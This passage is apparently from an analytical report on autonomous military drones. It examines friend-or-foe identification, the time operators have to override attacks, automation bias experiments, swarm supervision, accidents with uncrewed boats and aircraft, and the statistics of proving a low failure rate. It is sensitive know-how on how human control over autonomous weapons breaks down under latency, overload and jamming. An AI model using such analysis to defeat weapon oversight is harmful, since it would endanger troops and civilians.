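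Weight, cost and battery life discourage armies from putting transponders on cheap drones and on every soldier. Each device also needs secret codes, and an enemy who captures a device might use it to pass as a friend. The developers of UA DroneID are working on physical protection for captured modules. Frequent code changes limit the damage, but they require delivering new codes to thousands of devices near the front.

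Troops also have a good reason to switch such devices off, because a radio reply or a beacon can reveal their position to the enemy as well as to their own drones. Enemy artillery is usually a more immediate danger to an infantry squad than a friendly drone. The squad may therefore be safest with the device off, even if that removes the drone's only evidence that they are friendly.

A missing reply therefore does not prove that a target is hostile. In the earlier example of 20 friendly vehicles and one enemy vehicle, if 90 percent of the friendly vehicles answer a query, two friendly vehicles and the enemy vehicle stay silent. A silent vehicle is then twice as likely to be friendly as hostile. If silence and detector errors are independent, a drone that attacks only vehicles that its detector has flagged and that do not answer reduces the friendly share of its expected targets from 31 to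 about 4 percent. If jamming blocks all the replies, the share returns to 31 percent.

The same mistake can occur in software that works from pictures alone. *Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition* (2024) presents a method that treats familiar types of aircraft as friends and unfamiliar types as foes. An allied air force's new aircraft would count as an enemy until somebody added it to the familiar types. A safer system would have a third category, "unknown", and would not attack aircraft in it.

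### Would a machine do better than a frightened soldier?

Supporters of autonomy argue that soldiers also make terrible mistakes. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, told the BBC that an autonomous system can be more perceptive than a human and see the target sooner. CSIS also says that target-recognition software is faster and more accurate than human operators, partly because it does not tire. That is plausible when the pilot has spent hours watching poor video. But the CSIS study, which relied on interviews, also lists decoys, camouflage, fog and dense cities as conditions that confuse the software.

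Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade using his company's products had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 20 to 80 percent. In those attacks, a pilot chose the target and the software steered the drone towards it, so the figure measures aim, not the software's ability to tell friend from foe.

The evidence that AI is worse than humans at recognising objects in complex surroundings is no stronger. Cools and Maathuis report this, but they take the view from a single position paper. Their review also covers work only up to 2023, and detectors have improved since then.

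A US Marine officer, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pruden, said that 40 percent of the drones that Israeli forces knocked out during operations in Gaza were their own, according to DroneXL (2024). That share depends partly on how many friendly and enemy drones were flying, so it doesn't show how often soldiers misidentified friendly drones. For illustration, if ten friendly drones were in the air for every enemy one, and soldiers brought down 90 percent of the enemy drones and 6 percent of the friendly ones, 40 percent of the downed drones would be friendly. The share of wrong flags on the ground depends on the mix of friend and foe in the same way.

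Many of these mistakes also have little to do with fear or tiredness. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, which draws on The Moscow Times, reports that Russian fire groups often do not know the flight paths of friendly drones. 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site, attributes similar errors by Ukrainian interceptor crews partly to the drones' speed and the similarity between the two sides' models. Baker, in Business Insider, describes Ukrainian soldiers jamming their own reconnaissance drones because Russian ones use the same frequencies. Software with the same pictures and no flight plans would face the same problem. Sharing flight plans with the soldiers might prevent more accidents than replacing them with software.

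A fair comparison would show people and software the same recorded approaches, with the same time limit, maps and radio replies. Some people should be rested, and others should have been on duty all night. The recordings should include vehicles that both armies use, allied vehicles missing from the training data, bad weather, and flights that have strayed over friendly positions. Both the people and the software should be allowed to decline to attack.

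Researchers should compare how many friendly vehicles the software and the pilot would attack when both detect the same share of enemy vehicles. Software that flags 90 percent of enemy vehicles and 2 percent of friendly ones isn't necessarily worse than a pilot who flags 50 percent and 1 percent. If the developer raised the software's threshold until it also flagged only half of the enemy vehicles, it might then flag fewer than 1 percent of friendly ones. Researchers should also count the mistakes separately for each condition, since a good average could hide the fact that a detector fails on every snowy day.

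In such a trial, the people and the software would each have to judge about 2,300 independent sightings of friendly vehicles to distinguish a 2 percent error rate from a 1 percent rate by the usual statistical standards. Thousands of frames from a few videos would not be enough, because the same truck on the same road is essentially one sighting. Recordings also could not fully reproduce the fear of a soldier under fire, so the researchers would still need records from combat or demanding exercises, including the cases in which someone recognised a friendly vehicle and held fire.

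## Experiments on human supervision and the time to override

If a supervised drone mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one, the person watching it can send an override as long as the link is working. The command has to arrive before the drone reaches the truck.

### How twelve seconds shrink

The time available to override an attack is the distance to the target divided by the drone's speed. A drone that flies at 25 metres per second and selects a target 300 metres away will hit it 12 seconds later. In that time the operator has to notice the selection, identify the target, decide whether to stop the attack and transmit the command.

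The operator cannot use all 12 seconds. The drone needs room to turn away, and the picture and the command both take time to travel. What remains for noticing, understanding and deciding is

*t* = (*d* − *m*)/*v* − *L*,

where *d* is the distance at which the drone selects the target, *m* is the distance within which it can no longer avoid the target, *v* is its speed, and *L* is the total delay of picture and command. With a margin of 50 metres and a total delay of three seconds, the operator has seven seconds. Ukrainian pilots have reported delays of two to three seconds, so this is not an extreme case. At twice the speed only two seconds would remain, because the delay stays the same.

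| Situation | Time left to notice, understand and decide |
|---|---|
| Drone selects a target at 300 metres | 12 seconds |
| It cannot turn away in the last 50 metres | 10 seconds |
| Picture and command also take 3 seconds in total | 7 seconds |
| The operator also spends 5 seconds on another drone first | 2 seconds |
| There is no link | No override is possible |

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) measured how long a comparable check takes. Volunteers watched a simulated radar screen and labeled each moving object hostile or non-hostile. They clicked on an object, read details such as its speed, altitude, origin and identification response, and followed a decision tree. In preliminary tests this took 9 to 15 seconds per object. A drone operator who only glances at a video would be faster but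 would have less information.

### When several drones need attention at once

Suppose that each drone selects a target once every five minutes on average, at random moments, and that each check takes five seconds. An operator with ten drones then gets an average of two alerts a minute and is busy for a sixth of the time. But after any one alert, the chance that another drone raises one within the next 12 seconds is 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30 percent. With 60 drones, the checks would take all of the operator's time, and with 100 they would require an average of 100 seconds of work per minute.

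Real alerts would bunch together more than this, because drones that reach an enemy column together will select targets at about the same time. An operator who has time to spare on average may therefore have far too little when many alerts arrive at once.

Kaza and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by giving people 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects to label in two minutes. They used the results of the 18 people who completed at least 55 percent of their tasks. Anyone who followed the decision tree perfectly would have labelled 4.6 percent of the non-hostile objects hostile. The results roughly matched a simple model in which a person takes 12 seconds per object and finishes ten, and the computer labels the rest with about the accuracy of a coin toss. In that model, the rate of false hostile labels rises to about 20 percent when there are 15 objects.

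A drone would apply a fixed rule to unchecked selections rather than decide at random. If five of 15 selections go unchecked, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks none of them and a supervised weapon attacks all five. Overload therefore leaves some enemy targets unattacked when the weapon is semi-autonomous, and may lead the army to hit some of its own vehicles when the weapon is supervised.

### What an operator can check on a screen

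Selecting targets from further away gives the operator more time but a worse picture. The table assumes a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide. The camera sees a 7-metre-long truck from the side, and the truck has a friendly marking half a metre wide.

| Distance | Time to impact at 25 m/s | Length of truck on screen | Width of marking on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
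| 1 kilometre | 40 seconds | 8 pixels | Less than 1 pixel |
| 300 metres | 12 seconds | 26 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 100 metres | 4 seconds | 78 pixels | 6 pixels |

At 300 metres the operator can see that there is a vehicle, and perhaps that it is a truck. The marking may become recognisable at about 100 metres, four seconds before impact. With the same 50-metre margin and three-second delay, an override sent then would arrive a second too late. A zoom lens would help, but it shows less of the surroundings, from which the operator might have worked out which side controlled the road.

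A sharper picture also does not help the operator much in telling friend from enemy if both armies drive the same model of truck. The operator's check is not really independent, because the operator is looking at the same picture that misled the detector. The confidence score comes from that picture too. Even if the score is well calibrated, about 5 percent of identifications scored at 95 percent will be wrong, and the score does not show the operator which ones.

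To catch a mistake, the operator needs information the detector did not use. A map of friendly units would help if it showed how old each position was. The operator could also use the likely error in the drone's own position, or a recording from another drone showing where the truck had come from. All of this takes time to read, which is why the volunteers at the radar screen needed about 12 seconds per object rather than two.

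### Why people go along with the machine

People may fail to override a machine even when they have enough time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Cummings studied it in connection with the US Navy's Tomahawk missile, which controllers can redirect in flight. A test of a simple decision aid showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, finds mixed earlier evidence on whether time pressure makes the bias worse. When short of time, people relied on automation more in some experiments and less in others.

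*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final article published in 2024) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The experiment tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

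People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, those who knew least about AI switched about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with some background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people trust its advice more, until they know enough to be wary of it.

However, these participants did barely better than guessing in the practice rounds, getting an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft right even with no time limit. Somebody who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so the experiment probably reveals less about a trained operator who overrules his own correct judgement.

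In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. The cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, and the civilians 52 percent. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with advice, right or wrong, and the civilians in 9 percent. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8 and 18 percent. The gap remained after they controlled for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

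The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure may not indicate strong distrust of machines, because the number of trials suggests that it includes cases in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Distrust can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues recall that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification.

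This experiment tested only whether people could be misled into changing an answer. It did not test mistakes of inaction, such as a supervised drone's operator failing to stop a wrong attack. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action with the same result, so an operator may find it easier to let a doubtful attack continue than to stop one that might have been right.

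### An experiment with a drone's view

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to a drone operator's work. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets and saw a landscape from a quadcopter flying 25 metres up. When an object came into view, an aiming mark appeared over it, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. The participants had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target". They knew that the AI could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

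In dim light, participants were right about 84 percent of the time overall, but only 43.5 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Even when they felt very sure, they were right only about 58 percent of the time. Every trial had a coloured mark, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done in dim light without one.

Adding more people did not help. The researchers combined the recorded answers into simulated teams of eight that decided by majority vote. The teams were right 99 percent of the time when the AI was right and 42.6 percent of the time when it was wrong. Eight reviewers who see the same red mark can all make the same mistake, much as one jammer can disable several safeguards. The team results imply that the AI erred on about one trial in six, so the participants had many chances to learn not to trust it.

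The drone volunteers followed wrong advice far more often than the West Point cadets did. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but one difference could matter for drone design. The cadets had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the drone volunteers saw the coloured mark at once. A drone's display could likewise leave the vehicle unlabelled until the operator has identified it. That would take a second or two, and an operator with seven seconds might just have time for it.

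### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

A better detector leaves fewer mistakes for the operator to catch, but also makes the operator less likely to catch them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and defends software, cites Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's finding that experts are as prone to this complacency as novices, and that training does little to prevent it. It also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's observation from the 1980s that reliable automation leaves its supervisors short of practice, so they are least prepared when they have to take over.

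Another problem is that most overrides will be mistakes if the drones rarely select friendly vehicles. Suppose one selection in 1,000 is a friendly vehicle, and an operator stops 80 percent of the wrong attacks and 2 percent of the right ones. Per 1,000 selections, he will stop on average 0.8 wrong attacks and 20 right ones, so about 96 percent of his overrides will be mistakes. He stops 25 good attacks for each friendly vehicle he saves, which is probably worth it when the drones are cheap and the vehicle has a crew. But his commander will mostly see wasted drones, and may tell him to trust the machine more.

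An operator who gives in to that pressure is still formally in control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation's view that somebody who reflexively approves strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment". Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

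One way to keep operators alert would be to occasionally show them a recorded approach to a friendly vehicle without telling them it is a test. Airport security scanners similarly insert pictures of weapons into images of luggage. The army would also learn how many mistakes its operators catch, which would be hard to measure from real mistakes because they are rare.

### How many drones one person can supervise

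*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. At the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one person at a time commanded a swarm of drones and ground robots through a virtual-reality headset. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

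The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Only 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates were above the threshold for overload, or about half an hour in total. That half hour is more worrying if it came at critical moments than if it was spread thinly. Some measurements were also missing. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took the visual workload from a model, and the noise meter failed during every shift.

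Both commanders had helped develop the system. They rarely steered single robots. Instead, they started parts of a prepared plan or ordered a group to search a building, and software chose which robots to send. The targets carried printed codes that a robot could look up in a table, so the robot did not have to judge whose side a target was on, and the commander did not have to check that judgement in 12 seconds. The exercise is good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots, but it did not test whether one person can vet 100 robots' choices of target. Adams told Oregon State University that the work was a first step and not a final solution.

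Another team in the same programme divided the work differently. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles: a commander who followed the situation, an operator who gave the swarm its orders, an engineer who watched the network and each robot's state, a field operations officer and support staff. Even in the exercise with a single commander, other people served as safety spotters and changed batteries, so the number of drones per person depends a good deal on who is counted.

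DARPA has also flown teams of aircraft under one mission commander in a programme called CODE. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating such operations, some trials took place without communications or GPS. The aircraft could still cooperate, but a commander cannot stop them without communications.

"Fan-out" is the number of robots that one person can supervise at a required level of performance. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note that fan-out varies too much with the task and the display for any single number to be useful. They studied sudden changes in swarm size in two online experiments with 34 volunteers in total. The volunteers watched seven-second clips of moving drones, one of which vanished, and had to name its colour. They were less accurate when the swarm grew by eight or more drones from one clip to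 the next than when its size stayed constant. Growth by two or four drones made no clear difference.

The researchers acknowledge that naming the colour of a missing dot is very different from judging a target. But an operator would also face sudden growth in the number of drones to watch when jamming stops and a dozen reconnect at once, some of them already diving. Software could bring them back to the screen in order of urgency, but it could not do so gradually if several were seconds from impact.

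### What improves the odds

Better displays can make a large difference. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team of robots that explored tunnels under a single supervisor in another DARPA competition. The designers had planned for very little human involvement, but at the first event the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes misreported an object's type or location. His workload grew with the fleet, but a few small changes to the interface then reduced it drastically. He could take his time because the robots reported objects rather than attacking them. Bad displays can also undo good training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots.

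Software can also reserve the operator's attention for the cases that need it. In a second experiment by Kaza and colleagues, a computer sorted 30 objects per round and referred some of them to a person. Under one policy, it referred seven objects without considering what it had observed about each. Under the other, it referred the objects for which a human check would most reduce the expected penalty for errors, rarely more than nine. Fourteen people worked under both policies, and the second led to clearly lower penalties.

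This method could fail to prevent friendly fire because the computer uses its own estimate of the odds to choose which targets to refer to the operator. It would never refer a friendly tank that it confidently mistook for an enemy one. An army could also require the computer to refer every target selected within, say, a kilometre of a known friendly position, however confident the detector was. If too many drones selected targets there at once, the army would also have to limit how many could attack at a time, or the operator would again have to check 15 vehicles in two minutes.

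The simplest remedy is to have the drone circle before it dives. Circling for 30 seconds gives the operator 30 more seconds to override the attack, but it uses battery power and increases the risk that the enemy shoots the drone down or the target drives off. Another remedy is to assign fewer drones to each operator, but that requires more operators, and armies want autonomy partly so that they need fewer trained pilots.

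### How far volunteers resemble soldiers

Experiments on volunteers may overstate automation bias, since little depends on the volunteers' answers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without such evidence all had experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the other nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or expertise. A drone operator who knows that comrades are in the area has a strong reason to double-check.

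A human supervisor may also be exhausted. Kaza and colleagues let their volunteers rest between rounds, and the cadets' survey took about 12 minutes. The swarm exercise was harder, with the team spending an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, in weather so cold that the commanders kept their hand controllers warm inside their clothes. Sensors and radio links failed even though nobody was shooting at the team.

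In all the experiments with volunteers, people saw images without delay. The swarm's designers assumed a reliable link with little delay, although robots periodically lost contact when buildings blocked the signal. None of these studies measured how often a person can stop a drone from attacking a friendly vehicle over a slow or intermittent link. Under jamming, an operator may have only a few frozen frames, a red box around the target and a high confidence score, and have to judge whether the missing images would change the decision.

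## Accidents on test ranges and what testing can prove

On 23 June 2025, during a US Navy test off the coast of California, an uncrewed boat under tow switched to autonomous control and capsized the boat pulling it. The towboat's captain had no way to send an override. He ended up in the water but was not seriously injured.

Accidents on test ranges usually leave better evidence than accidents in combat, because witnesses can speak afterwards, somebody is often filming, and investigators can examine the drone. Most of the drones in the test-range accidents carried no weapon, so these accidents show how people lose control of drones but provide little evidence about how drones choose targets.

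### How a towed boat capsized the boat pulling it

Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog post that reprints a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, gives the most detailed account. The drones were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), fast boats made by the American company BlackSea Technologies. They belonged to Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of air and sea drones quickly. The defence contractor L3Harris and the start-up Anduril had each written software to run the boats, and the test was meant to try both. Support boats towed the GARCs out of the harbour. The GARCs' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off, and as a precaution nobody was to enable it until the boats were well out to sea.

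One of the GARCs with L3Harris's software lurched forward. Its autonomy mode had come on, which required the drone to stay at least 80 metres from all other objects. That rule is sensible in open water, but the drone was tied to a towboat. If the towline was shorter than 80 metres, as seems likely, no manoeuvre could satisfy the rule. The drone sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized.

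The drone, still attached, then turned back and sped toward the capsized boat, for reasons that remain unclear. A captain towing another GARC steered his own boat into the drone's path, and a third boat picked the man up. Three minutes had passed since the drone first moved.

A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent the drone a message that disabled the lock on its autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. Disabling a lock is not the same as starting an engine, so either the drone was already set to enter autonomy mode once unlocked, or it received a second command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) differs slightly, reporting that the mistaken command turned on the engine and the drone hit the towboat. Both accounts agree that a person sent a command by mistake.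 If one message both disabled the lock and started the engine, the lock did not protect against that mistake.

Engineers then added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands, and made each boat display its current mode prominently. The rival companies began to share safety lessons. The button is a good remedy because nobody can press it by mistake from a console on the dock, and a clear display might have warned the captain before he started towing. But neither would let him stop a drone already moving. He would need an emergency stop on the towboat, or at least a hook that releases the towline under load.

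### When stopping is the danger

In an exercise the month before, drone boats had the opposite problem when the Navy tried to launch 30 of them running Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal passage reprinted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that stopped at more than a dozen. Crews towed them to shore through the night and finished at nine the next morning.

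A group of boats adrift during an exercise is a hazard to every other vessel there, although idling when something goes wrong is a reasonable choice for a single boat on empty water. In a follow-up report, four sailors complained of continuous safety and security violations and said Anduril had misguided the military. They warned that people could die unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

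In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* (Chomsky), the company said that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place to find problems. It acknowledged a software fault, which it said it had fixed before testing resumed. That partly answers the sailors' warning about what would happen if nobody corrected the software, but not their complaint that the company's representatives had given them bad guidance.

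In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a Navy test and another collided with it. Jeans, who obtained videos of the accident for the news agency Reuters, reports that officials were trying to fix a software glitch when the second boat ran into the stalled boat's side and vaulted over its deck. According to The Maritime Executive, the stalled boat was probably a Corsair, made by the American company Saronic, and the other a GARC. The GARC came in fast, hit a wave, rode over the Corsair's bow and seemed to continue on its course. The video can't show whether the GARC's software failed to detect the Corsair or detected it too late to turn.

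Jeans cites one anonymous source with direct knowledge, who blamed both the June and the July accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside companies. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The company stood behind its product, and the pause doesn't prove that its software was at fault.

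The causes can still be separated to some extent. In May, and probably in July, software stopped boats that people wanted to keep moving, and the remedy is to correct the code or its settings. In June the software followed its collision rule and a person made the mistake, so retraining the operator or changing the controls would help more than rewriting the rule. Poor communication between programs and between people made matters worse. Two programs on the same boat can have conflicting records of which one is in control, and engineers can find such conflicts by testing the programs together. People can also lack information that a colleague has, as the captain did when the dock operator released the lock.

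### From drone boats to armed aircraft

At the time of the June accident, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat, according to Isegoria. Both types of boat from the July collision now have armed roles. Barrett (2026), in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*, reports that US forces used three Corsairs in July 2026 to strike a maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. That month the Navy also confirmed the first live-fire exercise with a GARC, in which it sank two old warships off Hawaii. Because a naval base doesn't move, planners can select it in advance, and striking it doesn't require software that picks its own targets.

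The mistaken command in the June accident is the part that applies most directly to aircraft. A crew could be handling a drone they believe is inactive when a message from somewhere else has put it into attack mode. The danger of a rule failing in a situation its designers did not plan for also applies to aircraft.

The same rescue would not work for a flying drone, because a boat can't block its path, and at 25 metres per second it covers 4.5 kilometres in three minutes. Idling also works less well for aircraft. A quadcopter can hover until its battery runs out, but a winged drone has to keep moving to stay in the air.

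Aircraft tests have also led to accidents. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes two failures of Anduril's Altius drone in US Air Force tests in November 2025. One fell 8,000 feet after a plane released it over Florida, and another spiralled down in a separate test. In January 2025, during an army exercise in Germany, the company's small Ghost X helicopter spun out of control and crashed near soldiers. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. Routine checks also revealed a software fault that made an Altius launch tube recoil in a way that raised safety concerns. The Daily Upside also reports that an Anduril interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

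These failures could injure a launch crew or people under the flight path, but piloted drones also have rotor failures, so it would be wrong to blame such crashes on autonomy.

Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* traces the April 2026 crash of the YFQ-42, one of the newest American combat drones, to a newly designed autopilot. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by 1 December an aircraft of the same type, flying over the Mojave Desert, had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target. Using a digital target is a safe way to test whether the missile leaves the bay properly, but a weak test of whether the aircraft would hold fire near a friendly jet, because no real jet was in the missile's path.

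Anduril has defended its record in general terms. *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025) describes its defence as a case for innovation by trial and error, and the company wrote that "we do fail … a lot". This defence has some merit, because a company that tests new designs hard will crash more drones than one that repeats an easy demonstration, and its product may end up safer. A list of accidents is therefore weak evidence about a drone's safety unless we also know how many flights went well.

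### What a run without failures proves

Suppose that every trial has the same chance *p* of a dangerous failure, and that the outcome of one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the solution is

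*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were higher, a failure-free run of that length would occur less than one time in 20. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the trials can't show that.

An army therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The table shows what test records of different lengths, all without a failure, would mean for a fleet that flies 3,000 sorties a day, or 90,000 a month. The daily figure is lower than the roughly 4,100 FPV drones that Ukrainian firms made each day in 2024.

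| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures per month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 270 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 27 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 |

Even after a thousand flights without a failure, this fleet could still have nine failures a day. Most of them would hurt nobody because no friendly unit would be within reach, but that protection depends on where the troops happen to be.

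Such a test is also hard to pass. A drone that fails once in 30,000 flights on average is three times as reliable as the standard requires, yet it would have only a 37 percent chance of completing 30,000 flights without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it would need to average no more than one failure in about 285,000 flights. The army could allow one failure, but would then need about 47,000 trials to reach the same conclusion.

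Anduril's published figures are much smaller. The company says one US Army brigade flew the Ghost X for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties. If none of those sorties had a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures would be about 0.75 percent per sortie. If one ended in a crash like the one in Germany, the bound would rise to about 1.2 percent. Either rate may be acceptable for a small reconnaissance helicopter, but at 0.75 percent the fleet in the table would have more than 22 dangerous failures a day.

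Anduril says the Altius has flown more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed, so the failure rate can't be calculated from those hours. The company also cites thousands of tests a year, but those cover many products, and a clean record for one drone is not evidence that another drone's rotor is reliable.

After a repair, testers have to decide which earlier flights still count. If a company dropped every failure from its record once it had repaired the cause, its record would always be perfect. Anduril fixed the fault with the launch tube, and "two days later, Altius flew successfully". With a single trial, the equation above gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the failure rate, so one successful flight rules out very little. The engineers may have had excellent reasons to trust the repair, but those reasons came from understanding the fault.

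Test reports should also count dangerous failures separately from failed missions, because rare dangerous failures hardly change the overall success rate. In defending its approach, Anduril cited the view that an "85 percent solution" available today is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late. That is persuasive if the remaining 15 percent of drones miss or fall in an empty field. But if even one in a thousand turned back towards its own lines, the drone would be a danger to its own side.

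### Why a test range differs from a front line

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, but the 3/*n* bound holds only for flights like those in the trials. Suppose a drone never fails in clear conditions and fails on 1 percent of flights under jamming. Its makers fly it 1,000 times, 100 of them under jamming. They have a 37 percent chance of seeing no failures, in which case they would report an upper bound of 0.3 percent. If 90 percent of its combat flights take place under jamming, its real failure rate will be 0.9 percent, three times the reported bound. It would be more honest to report a separate bound for each condition, since 100 flights under jamming without a failure support a bound of only 3 percent.

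Flights that never come near a friendly vehicle don't show whether the drone would attack one. If a friendly vehicle is in view on one flight in 20, an army would need 600,000 ordinary flights to collect 30,000 encounters. It would do better to place friendly vehicles in the search area and use drones without explosives.

Trials must also be independent. If an army launches ten identical drones at a time, on the same route and in the same weather, all ten may succeed or fail together. In that case 30,000 flights amount to only 3,000 trials, and the upper bound is 1 in 1,000.

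The June accident would probably not have appeared in such a count, because it happened while crews were towing the boats to the test area, before the trial of the autonomy software had begun. In the July accident, one of the two boats had stalled and people were trying to repair it. A drone's own crew is closest to it during transport, start-up, repair and recovery, so a test programme concerned with the crew's safety should treat these activities as trials too.

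Testing proves even less when an enemy is looking for the conditions in which a drone fails. If a fault appears under 1 percent of the jamming conditions on a test range, testers who choose conditions at random will see it about once in 100 flights. An enemy who notices the fault will try to reproduce those conditions every time. The failure rate then depends on what the enemy has learned, and no number of earlier flights can put a limit on it. Anduril's first Ghost drones in Ukraine struggled against Russian jamming, and a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misjudged how terrain and jamming could disrupt flight plans.

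Developers respond with new software, which creates another statistical problem. Anduril says it pushes updates to drones in combat "in real time". Suppose a developer makes 100 test flights a day and releases a new version every week. After a year without failures, it has 36,500 clean flights, enough for a bound of about 1 in 12,000 if they had all tested the same version. The current version has made at most 700 of them, enough for a bound of about 1 in 230. The older flights are still useful evidence about the current version if the update changed only a menu, but they provide very little if it changed the object detector. Refusing all updates would be worse, because the drone would keep every weakness the enemy had found.

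Software that worked well in one machine can also fail in a new one. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, reused navigation software that had flown successfully on the Ariane 4. The new rocket built up sideways speed faster, which made one number too large for the space the program had set aside for it. The main navigation computer and its backup ran the same software, so both shut down within a fraction of a second of each other. The rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch. A drone maker that moves its autopilot to a faster airframe takes a similar risk.

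### What simulation adds

In a simulation, the drone's real software receives artificial images and sensor readings and flies a simulated drone. A developer can safely run a million approaches overnight, including situations too dangerous to stage, such as a friendly convoy driving into the search area seconds before the attack. After each update, the developer can rerun all the old cases to check whether the new version has broken anything.

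A million simulated flights without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in a million, but only for the simulated world. If 1 percent of real missions involve something the simulation leaves out, such as an odd reflection from wet roads, and the drone fails on a tenth of those, its real failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, however many simulated flights it completes. A simulation of the June test would have revealed the danger only if someone had thought to include a towline, and a designer who had thought of that would probably have changed the boat without needing the simulation.

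Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at proving their absence. When the software attacks a friendly truck in simulation, developers can study the case and try to reproduce it on the range. They can also fly the same routes in the simulator and on the range and compare the results. If the real drone drifts 30 metres and the simulated one drifts 5, they should correct the simulator before relying on its failure rates.

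### Proving that small components are correct

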